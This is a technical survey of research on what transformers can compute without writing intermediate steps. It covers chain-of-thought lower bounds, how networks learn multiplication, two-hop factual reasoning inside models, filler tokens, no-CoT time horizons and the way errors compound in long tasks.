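Several theorems set a minimum number of steps. Peng and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as √(n/(Hdp)) to follow a long chain of lookups. Amiri and colleagues proved stronger bounds for any fixed number of layers and heads, assuming hard attention, where each head reads only the position with the highest score.

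| Task | Tokens needed, up to a constant factor | A method that works |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s in N bits even or odd (parity)? | N | write the running parity after each bit |
| Multiply two N-bit numbers | at least N for the middle bit | N log N for the whole product, using a Fourier transform |
| Find the median of N numbers | N | list the smaller half in order |
| Is there a path between two points of a network? | number of links × log(number of points) | search outwards from the start |

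The school method of multiplication takes about N² steps, so it is far from the shortest chain.

The proof shows that if the chain of thought is much shorter than the input, one can fix the values of part of the input so that every head attends only to that part. The model's answer then no longer depends on the rest. The model can still answer a question such as "are all the bits 1?", because a single 0 determines the answer and one head can find it. But parity depends on every bit, so a short chain can't be enough to compute it.

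Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers on parity with inputs of up to 500 bits. The models succeeded when their chains of thought included at least every third running parity and failed when they included fewer. Writing meaningless dots in place of results didn't help much. Under hard attention, the number of dots needed for parity would grow faster than any power of N. The content of the steps therefore matters as well as the computation time they allow.

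Many practical questions can be broken into a tree of smaller ones, some of which can be answered in parallel. To calculate (6 + 2) × (4 − 5), one can do the two brackets in either order but needs both results before multiplying. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) compares three ways to answer such questions. A transformer that writes no intermediate steps can solve every tree of depth L with L − 1 layers, since each layer handles one level. A recurrent network, which reads one input at a time and carries a fixed-size memory, needs memory that grows as log n for a tree of n nodes if the inputs arrive in a suitable order, but as n if they arrive in a bad one. A two-layer transformer can solve the tree if it writes n tokens of intermediate steps.

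Each method therefore needs more layers, more memory or more text as n grows. The bounds on memory are unconditional, but the proof that a fixed number of layers is not enough relies on an unproven conjecture. Under the same conjecture, the number of written tokens must grow faster than log n. Whether fewer than n tokens could be enough is still an open question at the precision that Yehudai and colleagues assume.

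### What the bounds imply for a short problem

Peng and colleagues call results like these "mere warnings". All of the results are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as the problem grows without limit. They don't give the number of digits at which a particular model will start to fail. Most also concern the worst case, so a model could do well on nearly all inputs of a given length without contradicting the theorem.

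Models can also fail on problems far too small for a bound to apply. The three people in Peng and colleagues' proof can use any encoding they like, whereas an attention layer can only send weighted sums, so the proof overestimates what the layer can do.

Qwen3.5-397B fails on problems with five to seven nested operations when it answers without written steps, but failure on such short problems is weak evidence that the architecture can't solve them. In the construction of Yehudai and colleagues, a tree of that depth needs about six layers, and large models have many more. Their construction gives the model the tree's structure in advance, while Qwen has to work it out from the text. Even so, it seems more likely that training had not produced the right computation than that no weights could perform it.

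### Tasks that a network can express but rarely learns

Parity is the standard example of a function that some transformers compute with hand-chosen weights but that ordinary training on long inputs usually fails to teach. Amiri and colleagues explain this using sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time, which for parity is all of them. Hahn and Rofin had already proved that a transformer can represent such a function on long inputs only with weights so finely tuned that a small change ruins the result. Training adjusts the weights gradually and rarely settles on such weights.

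The middle digits of a product are also highly sensitive, while the digits of a sum are not. This fits the long-standing observation that transformers learn addition much more easily than multiplication. When Amiri and colleagues trained a transformer on 12-digit multiplication, it predicted the first and last digits exactly but the middle digits much less accurately.

Training on intermediate steps can make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a version of parity in which only a secret subset of k of the n bits counts. The difficulty is finding the subset, which is different from the difficulty of ordinary parity. Earlier work had proved that training with gradients of limited precision, on a reasonable number of examples, does no better than chance when the examples include only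 final answers. Huang and colleagues split the calculation into a tree of two-bit parities, trained the network with all the intermediate values, and then removed those values one level at a time. They proved that the network learns the task in log₂ k stages and can then answer in a single pass.

The network in the theorem is much simpler than a language model. The rule for combining two bits is built in, and the attention pattern follows the levels of the tree, so the network only has to learn which positions to read. Still, the theorem is a clear case in which the contents of the training data determine whether the same network can learn a task.

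### Taking the steps away

This way of training is called implicit chain of thought. In an early version, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) trained a model to imitate the internal states of another model that had learned to write its steps. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) presents a simpler method that works better.

To multiply 12 × 34, with every number written lowest digit first, the model first learns to write the partial products 48 and 360 as "8 4 + 0 6 3", followed by the answer, "8 0 4". Training then removes the first token of the steps, so the model has to continue from "4 + 0 6 3". After six removals no steps are left, and the model gives the answer directly. The actual experiments removed several tokens per pass through the data, with small random variations to make each change less abrupt.

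GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million weights, reached 99% accuracy in this way on nine-digit by nine-digit multiplication, which takes 246 tokens when the steps are written out. When trained only on questions and answers, it scored 29% on four-digit by four-digit problems and 0% on seven-digit by seven-digit ones. The same model could not absorb all the steps for 11-digit numbers. On the school word problems of GSM8K, a larger model, Mistral 7B, scored 51% after this training, 38% after training without steps, and 68% when it wrote the steps out.

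### How one network multiplies

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined what such a model had learned. They trained a very small transformer, with two layers and four heads per layer, to multiply four-digit numbers. It got 100% right when trained with implicit chain of thought, but about 1% when trained the ordinary way on the same 80,800 problems. A 12-layer network trained the ordinary way did no better.

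To see what the network has to compute, number the digits of the factors from the right, as a₀, a₁ and so on, and b₀, b₁ and so on. For column k of the product,

sₖ = the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k

ĉₖ = sₖ + the carry from column k − 1.

The last digit of ĉₖ is the product's digit in column k, and any remaining digits form the next carry. For 12 × 34, column 0 gives 2 × 4 = 8. Column 1 gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. Column 2 gives 1 × 3 plus the carry, which is 4, so the product is 408. When both numbers have four digits, column 3 is the sum of four products and a carry that depends on all the columns to its right.

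The successful network splits this work between its two layers. In the first layer, each head attends to a pair of digits, one from each factor, and stores information about their product at the current position. In the second layer, the position that predicts a digit attends to the earlier positions where the relevant pairs are stored. To predict the hundreds digit, for example, it attends to the position of b₀, where the first layer stored the pair (a₂, b₀), and the position of b₂, where the first layer stored the pairs (a₁, b₁) and (a₀, b₂). Other stored pairs provide the information needed for the carry. Together, these steps implement the previous section's computation graph across the text positions.

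Two tests support this account. When Bai and colleagues changed one input digit, the successful network's predictions changed for the output digits that depend on it, but the other network's predictions for the middle digits did not respond properly to the earlier input digits. A simple linear formula also recovered ĉₖ much more accurately from the successful network's internal vectors than from the other network's.

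Ordinary training got stuck partway. The network soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the hundreds digit, but never the four in between. It got 81% of individual digits right, an average of about one and a half wrong digits per product, so nearly every product was wrong. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports a related pattern when transformers multiply a 50-digit number by a single digit. They learned the answer's digits from both ends at once, in an order that followed the statistical dependence between input and output digits. Models first learn whatever is easiest to predict, even if a procedure would produce it last.

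Bai and colleagues then repaired ordinary training without any written steps. They attached a small linear readout to two heads in the second layer and trained it to predict ĉₖ for each column. This added a second penalty to the usual one:

total loss = loss on the answer digits + λ × mean squared error in ĉₖ,

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The same two-layer network then reached 99%. It had been large enough all along, so its original failure was one of learning. The repair does require a programmer who already knows the algorithm and can supply its intermediate values, and few language tasks come with such a list.

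### Is the line of digits to blame?

The failure of ordinary training is less general than Bai and colleagues' title suggests. Deng and colleagues' 29% for GPT-2 Small came from ordinary training on ten times as many problems. They also cite a two-billion-weight model that reached 95% on four-digit products without written steps.

The format of the numbers can matter even more. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers on a million four-digit problems, again with answers only. Their best network got 89% of products right with a space between digits and 1% without spaces. Two other runs with spaces reached 80% and 78%.

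The model predicts each digit from the position just before it. With spaces, that position holds no digit, and the network stores the incoming carry there. Satariyan and colleagues found that the carry is represented as an angle on a ring. They then replaced the stored vector for column 3 with one from a problem that had the same column sum but a different carry. When they did this after the fifth of the six layers, the output digit changed to match the new carry in 84% of cases.

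So ordinary training can teach a network the long-range dependencies in multiplication if the text includes spaces. The evidence comes from one network size and includes only one run without spaces. It is also unclear whether the spaces help by freeing a position from other work, by giving the network more positions to compute in, or by making the columns easier to line up.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, goes further and argues that multiplication is not a long-range problem at all. On this view the difficulty comes from writing the numbers in a line and processing them with a transformer. Wei's alternative starts with a grid in which the cell in row i and column j holds aᵢ × bⱼ, for numbers in binary. A simple rule then applies everywhere at once. Values move diagonally towards the first column, and any cell in that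 column that holds 2 or more keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next row. For 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary, the first column changes like this:

1, 1, 0, 0 → 1, 2, 1, 0 → 1, 0, 2, 0 → 1, 0, 0, 1.

Read with the lowest bit first, the last line is 9.

Wei trained a neural cellular automaton, a small network that updates each cell from its immediate neighbours, to carry out this rule. The network has 321 weights and learned from numbers of two to six bits, yet it multiplied every test pair correctly at every length tested, up to 4,096 bits, or about 1,200 decimal digits per number. Two-layer transformers trained on the same grids predicted single updates perfectly but failed on larger grids when they had to apply the update repeatedly.

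The network learned a procedure that works far beyond its training sizes, which GPT-3 had not. But the setup makes the task much easier. The grid already contains every partial product, so the network only has to add and carry. It is trained on the correct next state of the grid at each step, which is as much supervision as a fully written chain of thought. The number of updates also grows with the length of the numbers, reaching 4,106 for 4,096 bits. Information still travels from one end of the number to the other one cell at a time, so the result is compatible with the lower bounds on written steps.

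The grid alone does not explain the success either, since the transformers had it too. The automaton also applies the same rule at every cell and every step, so nothing in the rule can depend on the length of the numbers. Bai and colleagues asked a different question: how a transformer can multiply digits in a line and answer without writing steps. Their explanation of why training fails in that setting stands, though spaces and more data can change the outcome. Wei is right that multiplication itself is not the difficulty. But a language model receives its problems as lines of text, so it has to build any better layout internally or in writing.

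The studies also use different criteria for success. Bai and colleagues and Satariyan and colleagues tested their networks only on four-digit problems. Both networks contain and use intermediate values, so they do more than match remembered answers. But as with GPT-3, the procedure may work only on numbers of the length used in training.

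## Combining known facts without writing the steps

"Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" is a two-hop question because answering it requires recalling two facts, first that John Lennon performed the song and then that his wife was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, since he connects the two facts but isn't named in the question. A model that has to answer without first writing his name must identify him and use that information inside the network, which is a form of latent reasoning.

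Bai and colleagues had to train their small networks specifically to multiply without writing the steps. Two-hop questions test whether general training on text produces a similar ability to combine facts stored in a model's weights. The lower bounds on composition don't rule out this ability, since a large model has many more layers than two lookups require in principle.

### The compositionality gap

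A wrong answer to a two-hop question means little if the model doesn't know one of the facts. In 2022, Press and colleagues therefore looked only at questions for which a model could answer both one-hop questions correctly. The compositionality gap is the share of these that it still gets wrong when the two hops are combined:

gap = (both single facts right, combined answer wrong) / (both single facts right).

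If a model knows both facts needed for each of 500 two-hop questions but answers only 300 of the questions correctly, the gap is 200/500, or 40%. Press and colleagues found a gap of about this size in the GPT-3 family, and it did not shrink in the larger models, up to 175 billion weights. The independence baseline predicts a gap close to zero, since the model gets each individual fact right on the selected questions.

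In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement on newer models, using four tasks with 100 examples each. In one task, the model gets an English word and has to give the Spanish translation of its opposite. In another, it gets a book title and has to give the author's year of birth.

| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
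|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion weights | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion weights | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than the 70-billion one. The two reasoning models still missed some questions, even though they could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering. The main tests showed the models ten solved examples instead of asking a question in words. Some errors may therefore come from misunderstanding the task, which is presumably harder to infer for two hops than for one.

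Correct answers can also be misleading. "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" often occur in the same texts, so a model could connect them without using Lennon. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such cases by asking each model incomplete questions. They dropped a question if the model completed either "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is" with Yoko Ono. This removes the crudest shortcuts, though a model could still have memorized the answer to the full question.

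### Two lookups in one pass

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the two hops separately, with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They first checked whether mentioning the song made the model recall Stevie Wonder more strongly. They then checked whether stronger recall of Wonder made the model use its stored information about his mother. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first hop and only moderate for the second. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

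Biran and colleagues worked out where each hop takes place inside six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Their main tool was Patchscopes, which copies a vector from one run of the model into a second prompt that asks the model to describe an entity. If the model then described John Lennon, they took the copied vector to encode him. They found the following sequence.

1. In the early layers, the vector at the end of "the performer of Imagine" comes to encode John Lennon.
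2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last position of the prompt.
3. In later layers, the vector at the last position comes to encode Yoko Ono, mostly through the feed-forward networks.

In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity was first readable at layer 9 on average, and the answer at about layer 13 or 14. When the model knew both facts but failed to combine them, the bridge entity was first readable at about layer 12. The answer was readable in only 40% of these cases, at about layer 17.

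A delay of a few layers can matter because a network does not store every fact in every layer. Suppose the fact about Lennon's wife is available only around layer 10. If the question names Lennon, his name is already present at that layer. In the two-hop question, Lennon may not appear in the vectors until layer 12, and they cannot go back through layer 10 to retrieve the fact about his wife.

Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with a procedure called back-patching. They took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and position, some choice of layers produced the right answer. These rates are generous because a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. The results show that the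 network often had what it needed to answer, but they are weaker evidence that lateness caused each failure.

Later work has begun to identify the components that carry the bridge entity. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) searches for attention heads that matter when the model must work out the bridge entity but not when the question supplies it. In one example, the question was in Korean and the bridge entity was Australia. A vector from a layer containing such a head made the model write "Australia".

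Models seem to reach some correct answers directly, without computing the intermediate result. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined Llama 3 3B as it translated a word's opposite into Spanish, and they could read the opposite in the middle layers before the translation appeared. When the model gave the birth year of a film's director, however, they found no sign of the director. The direct route was more common in tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input word's vector gives roughly the vector of the answer. Accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate result was readable, so a model can be right without computing that result first.

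The order of the steps is also less strict in longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with two, three and four hops in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. In Llama, the bridge entity in two-hop questions was first readable at about layer 5 and the answer at about layer 10, in line with the earlier account. On four-hop questions, the final answer was first readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity, at 5.6. This order would not be possible if the model found each entity from the previous one.

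They propose that the early layers recall many plausible answers from the surrounding words, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them. For example, if a question asks for the capital of some country, the network might recall several capitals before it has identified the country. But information can be readable from a layer without affecting the output. Liu and colleagues disturbed the early layers at the last positions, which strongly affected the answers of the weaker GPT-J but had much less effect on those of Llama 3. The hop-by-hop account still describes two-hop questions well, but it is incomplete for longer ones, at least in models of this size.

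### Joining invented facts

With real facts, researchers can rarely rule out that the training data contained the answer to a two-hop question. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing facts about 693 trios, such as Russ, who is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the single facts, with each question in 30 wordings. For 450 of the trios, the training also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn the skill. They reserved the other 243 trios for testing.

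This design rules out two common shortcuts. The original training data contained nothing about the characters, so a model could not have memorized where Russ's spouse was born. For the test trios, no fine-tuning example mentioned Russ together with Showing, so the model could not learn a direct association between them. To do better than guessing, it had to connect Russ to Hay and Hay to Showing.

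All the models learned the individual facts. They combined the facts well when they could write the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer directly.

Balesni and colleagues tried two ways of fixing this in Llama 3 8B. They trained the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, which forced the right order, but the model still failed. A wrong order could explain only about half of the failures, because facts stored in random layers would be in the right order about half the time. They also added a training signal that pushed the vector at layer 10 to encode the bridge entity. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

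The outcome was different when the second fact came from ordinary pretraining. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and had already learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written steps. Because Nadia is fictional, the model can't have memorized these answers, so this is strong evidence that it can reason through a bridge entity (here, Scala).

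But 20% is still low. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones. If it succeeded only when it could recall both facts, it combined about 20/65, or 31%, of the pairs it could recall, which leaves a compositionality gap of roughly 70%.

The models could also combine two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is less informative, because a model can learn to associate Russ with Showing directly.

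Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem is how the network represents the bridge entity. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches it to produce a vector for Hay that works as an output, whereas training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to use the word "Hay" as an input. This training doesn't make the two representations interchangeable. When the model writes its steps, it outputs the word and then reads it back as input, which solves the problem.

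Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found support for this idea in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on made-up symbols. The network saw every fact by itself, but only some also appeared in two-hop examples. It learned to answer new two-hop questions if their second fact had been part of a two-hop example, even when the first had not. If the second fact had appeared only by itself, the network failed however long the training continued.

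The difference comes from the upper layers. For a single fact, the lower layers had found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only had to convert it into an output. The upper layers had not learned to take a bridge entity from the lower layers and look up a second fact. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers to do this with the missing facts, accuracy on the failed combinations rose substantially.

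The same account would fit the results with Scala. Ordinary text often refers to things by description, so a well-known fact about a programming language, unlike a newly invented fact about Hay, has probably served as a second hop many times during pretraining. Balesni and colleagues do not explain this difference.

### What newer models can do

Most of these experiments used models with 70 billion weights or fewer. In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tested larger commercial models on questions that combine unrelated facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Without written steps, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

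These are unadjusted accuracies, so some errors may come from facts the model didn't know. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning cannot be switched off completely, so there is also a small chance that it sometimes reasoned in text that its interface did not return. Greenblatt used a special prompt to prevent reasoning and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong.

Adding filler tokens, which have no relevant content, between the question and the answer also raised Gemini's accuracy. With a count from 1 to 300, accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions.

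*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied why filler helps, using two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to compute sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon (74 + 6 = 80), which requires two parallel lookups and an addition. When DeepSeek V3 processed a row of dots after the question, its internal vectors encoded the first number at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were still readable in its vectors but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

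What the model stores at the filler positions affects its answer. In another test, Brauer and colleagues took two questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored attention data for the dots from the first question into the run on the second. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the second run's predictions. The dots give the model extra positions for computation but no extra layers, and the intermediate values appeared in the same order across the layers as they did without dots. Dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on systems of equations and from 61% to 70% on two-hop questions about letters in names, but only from 21% to 24% on sums of two facts.

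Some newer models need less help. GPT-5.5 was close to perfect on Baherwani and colleagues' arithmetic and four-digit multiplication tests even without filler. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi hop reasoning without chain of thought* compares two later OpenAI models on multi-hop questions. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on all of them, while GPT-6 Astra did well on some and failed others. The questions were chosen as instructive examples, so the results do not give a general success rate.

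### Measuring it in human time

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describe a broader measure, developed with a larger team. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and other areas, and prevented them from writing any reasoning before the answer. For each model they fitted a curve of success against the time a person needs for the question. If t is that time, the curve has the form

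success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where b sets how steeply success falls. At t = h the rate is 50%, and h is the model's time horizon.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. The horizon has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. A second scale measures each question by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve it. On this scale, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was similar, at 437 days.

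The growth trend is more reliable than the three-minute estimate. Human times were not available for every benchmark, so Ward and colleagues ran small trials for some and used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for others. The trend held when they kept only questions with measured times, and when they left out any single model. But tasks that take a person three minutes can involve very different numbers of dependent steps. A person may spend most of that time reading or doing arithmetic that a model can do in parallel, and some of the questions mainly test recall. A longer horizon therefore doesn't mean the model can make proportionally more hops. Ward and colleagues also regard their figures as a lower bound, since reasoning models don't usually answer without reasoning.

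### Does success depend on what the model saw in training?

Experiments with small models suggest that a model's ability to combine facts about a person depends largely on whether its pretraining data already combined facts about that person. For *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some people also appeared in two-hop statements, which combine two facts, while the rest appeared only in single facts. After fine-tuning on two-hop questions, the best model correctly answered up to 76% of new questions about the first group, but only about 1% about the second. It recalled 82% of the single facts about the second group, so missing facts cannot explain the difference.

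Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to combined facts in pretraining is necessary, and that it teaches associations about particular people instead of a general rule. On their own, pretraining examples that named the bridge entity led to only 2% accuracy. The examples that worked left it out, as the test questions did. Some of those examples may have stated the facts the questions later asked for, in which case part of the 76% would be recall.

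Greenblatt's results count against the strongest version of this conclusion. Few texts can have mentioned the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death, so a large model does not need to have seen each combination of facts. Zhang and colleagues found a weaker condition, which only requires the second fact to have served as a second hop somewhere. Training on trillions of tokens should meet this condition for many well-known facts. If so, models should do better on questions about better-known facts, but the evidence is mixed. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52% on such questions, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

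A model may also fail to learn to combine facts at all. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on one or two trillion tokens of ordinary text, and tested them with all the facts in the prompt. Three sentences stated people's birth years, such as "Ann was born in 1987", and three more linked other people to these years, such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model then had to give Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. Nearly every model scored within five points of that, although each could retrieve a directly stated year at least 99% of the time. Only the 8-billion-weight transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the facts.

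Models of this size had therefore barely begun to learn two-hop lookup, even when they didn't have to recall any facts from their weights. Allen-Zhu tested them right after pretraining, before training on instructions or reasoning, and expects that larger models may learn the skill. At least one larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, has learned it. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem several times, the model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

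When a model has to recall the facts from its weights, longer chains are still much harder. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 60% on two hops and 34% on three. If each additional hop succeeded 60% of the time, its accuracy would be 36% on three hops and 22% on four. Its actual accuracy on four hops was near chance, so something other than compounding errors must limit it. Yao, Du and colleagues offer a possible reason in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. The number of layers their GPT-2-style models needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, while the amount of training data needed grew exponentially.

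## How errors grow over long solutions

Writing out the steps turns a hard question into a series of easier ones, but it also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a solution needs hundreds of steps and each one uses the last result, even a rare mistake can make the final answer wrong. Some researchers have concluded that language models are bound to fail on long tasks. They assume that a model makes errors at a constant rate and rarely recovers from them, so its chance of success falls exponentially with length.

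### Two propositions about compounding

Dziri and colleagues proved one proposition about pieces of work done separately and another about steps done in a chain. Long multiplication is an example of separate pieces. To multiply an m-digit number by an n-digit one, a solver can multiply the first number by each digit of the second and add up the n products, each shifted into place. Suppose the addition is always right and each product is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. All n products are then right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The total can also come out right by accident if errors cancel, for example if the product for the units digit is 10 too large and the product for the tens digit is 1 too small. If this happens in at most a fraction cₙ of the cases with errors, then

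probability of success ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ + cₙ[1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ].

In multiplication, cₙ also shrinks exponentially as n grows. So a model that adds perfectly but sometimes gets the single-digit products wrong will almost certainly fail once the second number is long enough.

Carrying in multiplication is an example of a chain. Let s(n) be the probability that the value after n steps is right. This can happen in two ways. Either the previous value was right and the model made no error, which has probability (1 − ε)s(n − 1), or the previous value was wrong and the model still arrived at the right one. If the chance of such a recovery is at most c, then

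s(n) ≤ (1 − ε)s(n − 1) + c[1 − s(n − 1)] = (1 − ε − c)s(n − 1) + c.

Setting s(n) equal to s(n − 1) gives the level at which this bound settles, L = c/(c + ε). The gap between the bound and L shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε − c at each step. Since s(0) = 1,

s(n) ≤ L + (1 − L)(1 − ε − c)ⁿ.

The bound on success therefore falls exponentially towards L. (The informal wording in *Faith and Fate* has the probability of failure decreasing instead, but the proofs show the opposite.)

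Without recovery, L is zero and the bound is (1 − ε)ⁿ, the same as the independence baseline. A model that gets 1% of steps wrong then has a 50% chance of success at about 69 steps, and one that gets 0.1% wrong has the same chance at about 693. A small chance of recovery changes this a great deal. The table shows the chance of success for an error rate of 1%, assuming c is the exact chance of recovery at each step.

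| Chance of recovery | After 69 steps | After 693 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 51% | 9% | 9% |
| 1% | 62% | 50% | 50% |
| 9% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Dziri and colleagues argue that c is much smaller than ε, because a step that starts from a wrong value would reach the right one only by chance, which is unlikely when the step has many possible results. This argument is reasonable for long multiplication but less convincing for their sum task and puzzle, where the models often wrote right values that did not follow from the wrong ones before them. It also leaves out deliberate recovery, in which a model rereads its work and corrects the error.

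Neither proof depends on how transformers work. As Dziri and colleagues note, the propositions apply to any solver that is accurate but imperfect, which would include a careful person who never checks their work. Whether they predict failure for a particular language model depends on its values of ε and c.

### The plan supplied, only the execution left

The same formula also has an optimistic reading, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from an error, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

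H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A small gain in single-step accuracy, from 99% to 99.9%, lets a model get through ten times as many steps before making an error. Sinha and colleagues trace the formula's assumptions to a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which had a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Pessimists and optimists use the same curve, but pessimists hold the error rate fixed, while optimists expect it to keep falling.

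To test these assumptions, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that measures only execution mistakes. A model can fail a long task because it has a bad plan, lacks a fact, or makes mistakes while carrying out a good plan. Their prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn the user names a word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 45, "river" is −30 and "stone" is 7, the correct replies are 45, 15 and 22. The model doesn't have to know the numbers beforehand or plan the steps, because the prompt includes the dictionary and the user chooses each word.

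Seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to reply with only the total. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be over 4% per turn to produce this result, which is hard to reconcile with an almost perfect first turn.

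Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy still fell as the runs went on, which makes long tasks harder than the formula predicts from a constant error rate. Larger models lasted for many more turns, although the task requires no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

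### Self-conditioning

Accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. If the artificial replies contain no errors, any decline since the first turn must come from length. If accuracy falls further as the share of errors rises, the errors also lower accuracy.

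Both length and earlier errors lowered accuracy. The harm from errors is called self-conditioning, and it affected larger models too. When the history contained no errors, three models with more than 200 billion weights (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100, so size had largely solved the problem of length at this range. But their accuracy still dropped as the share of planted errors in the history grew.

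The proposed explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way. After a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. The same tendency helps when a prompt contains correct examples to imitate, which may be why bigger models do not lose it.

The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models when their reasoning mode was switched on. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the task right instead of continuing the text, or that the model may approach each turn afresh because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. Writing out steps was not enough on its own, since ordinary models prompted to reason step by step still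 did worse after planted errors.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) examines which part of a long task suffers when extra blocks of text are added to a model's input. The models in the study kept a counter, which they wrote down and read back at every step. The extra blocks damaged the counter far more than they damaged the processing within a step, which suggests that the value carried from step to step is the fragile part.

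Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents, which are models that act through tools over many turns. They judged that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the simulated shopping site WebShop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. These figures are rough because they depend on a reader's judgement of why an agent repeated itself. An agent can also repeat a failed search because it has not found a better approach.

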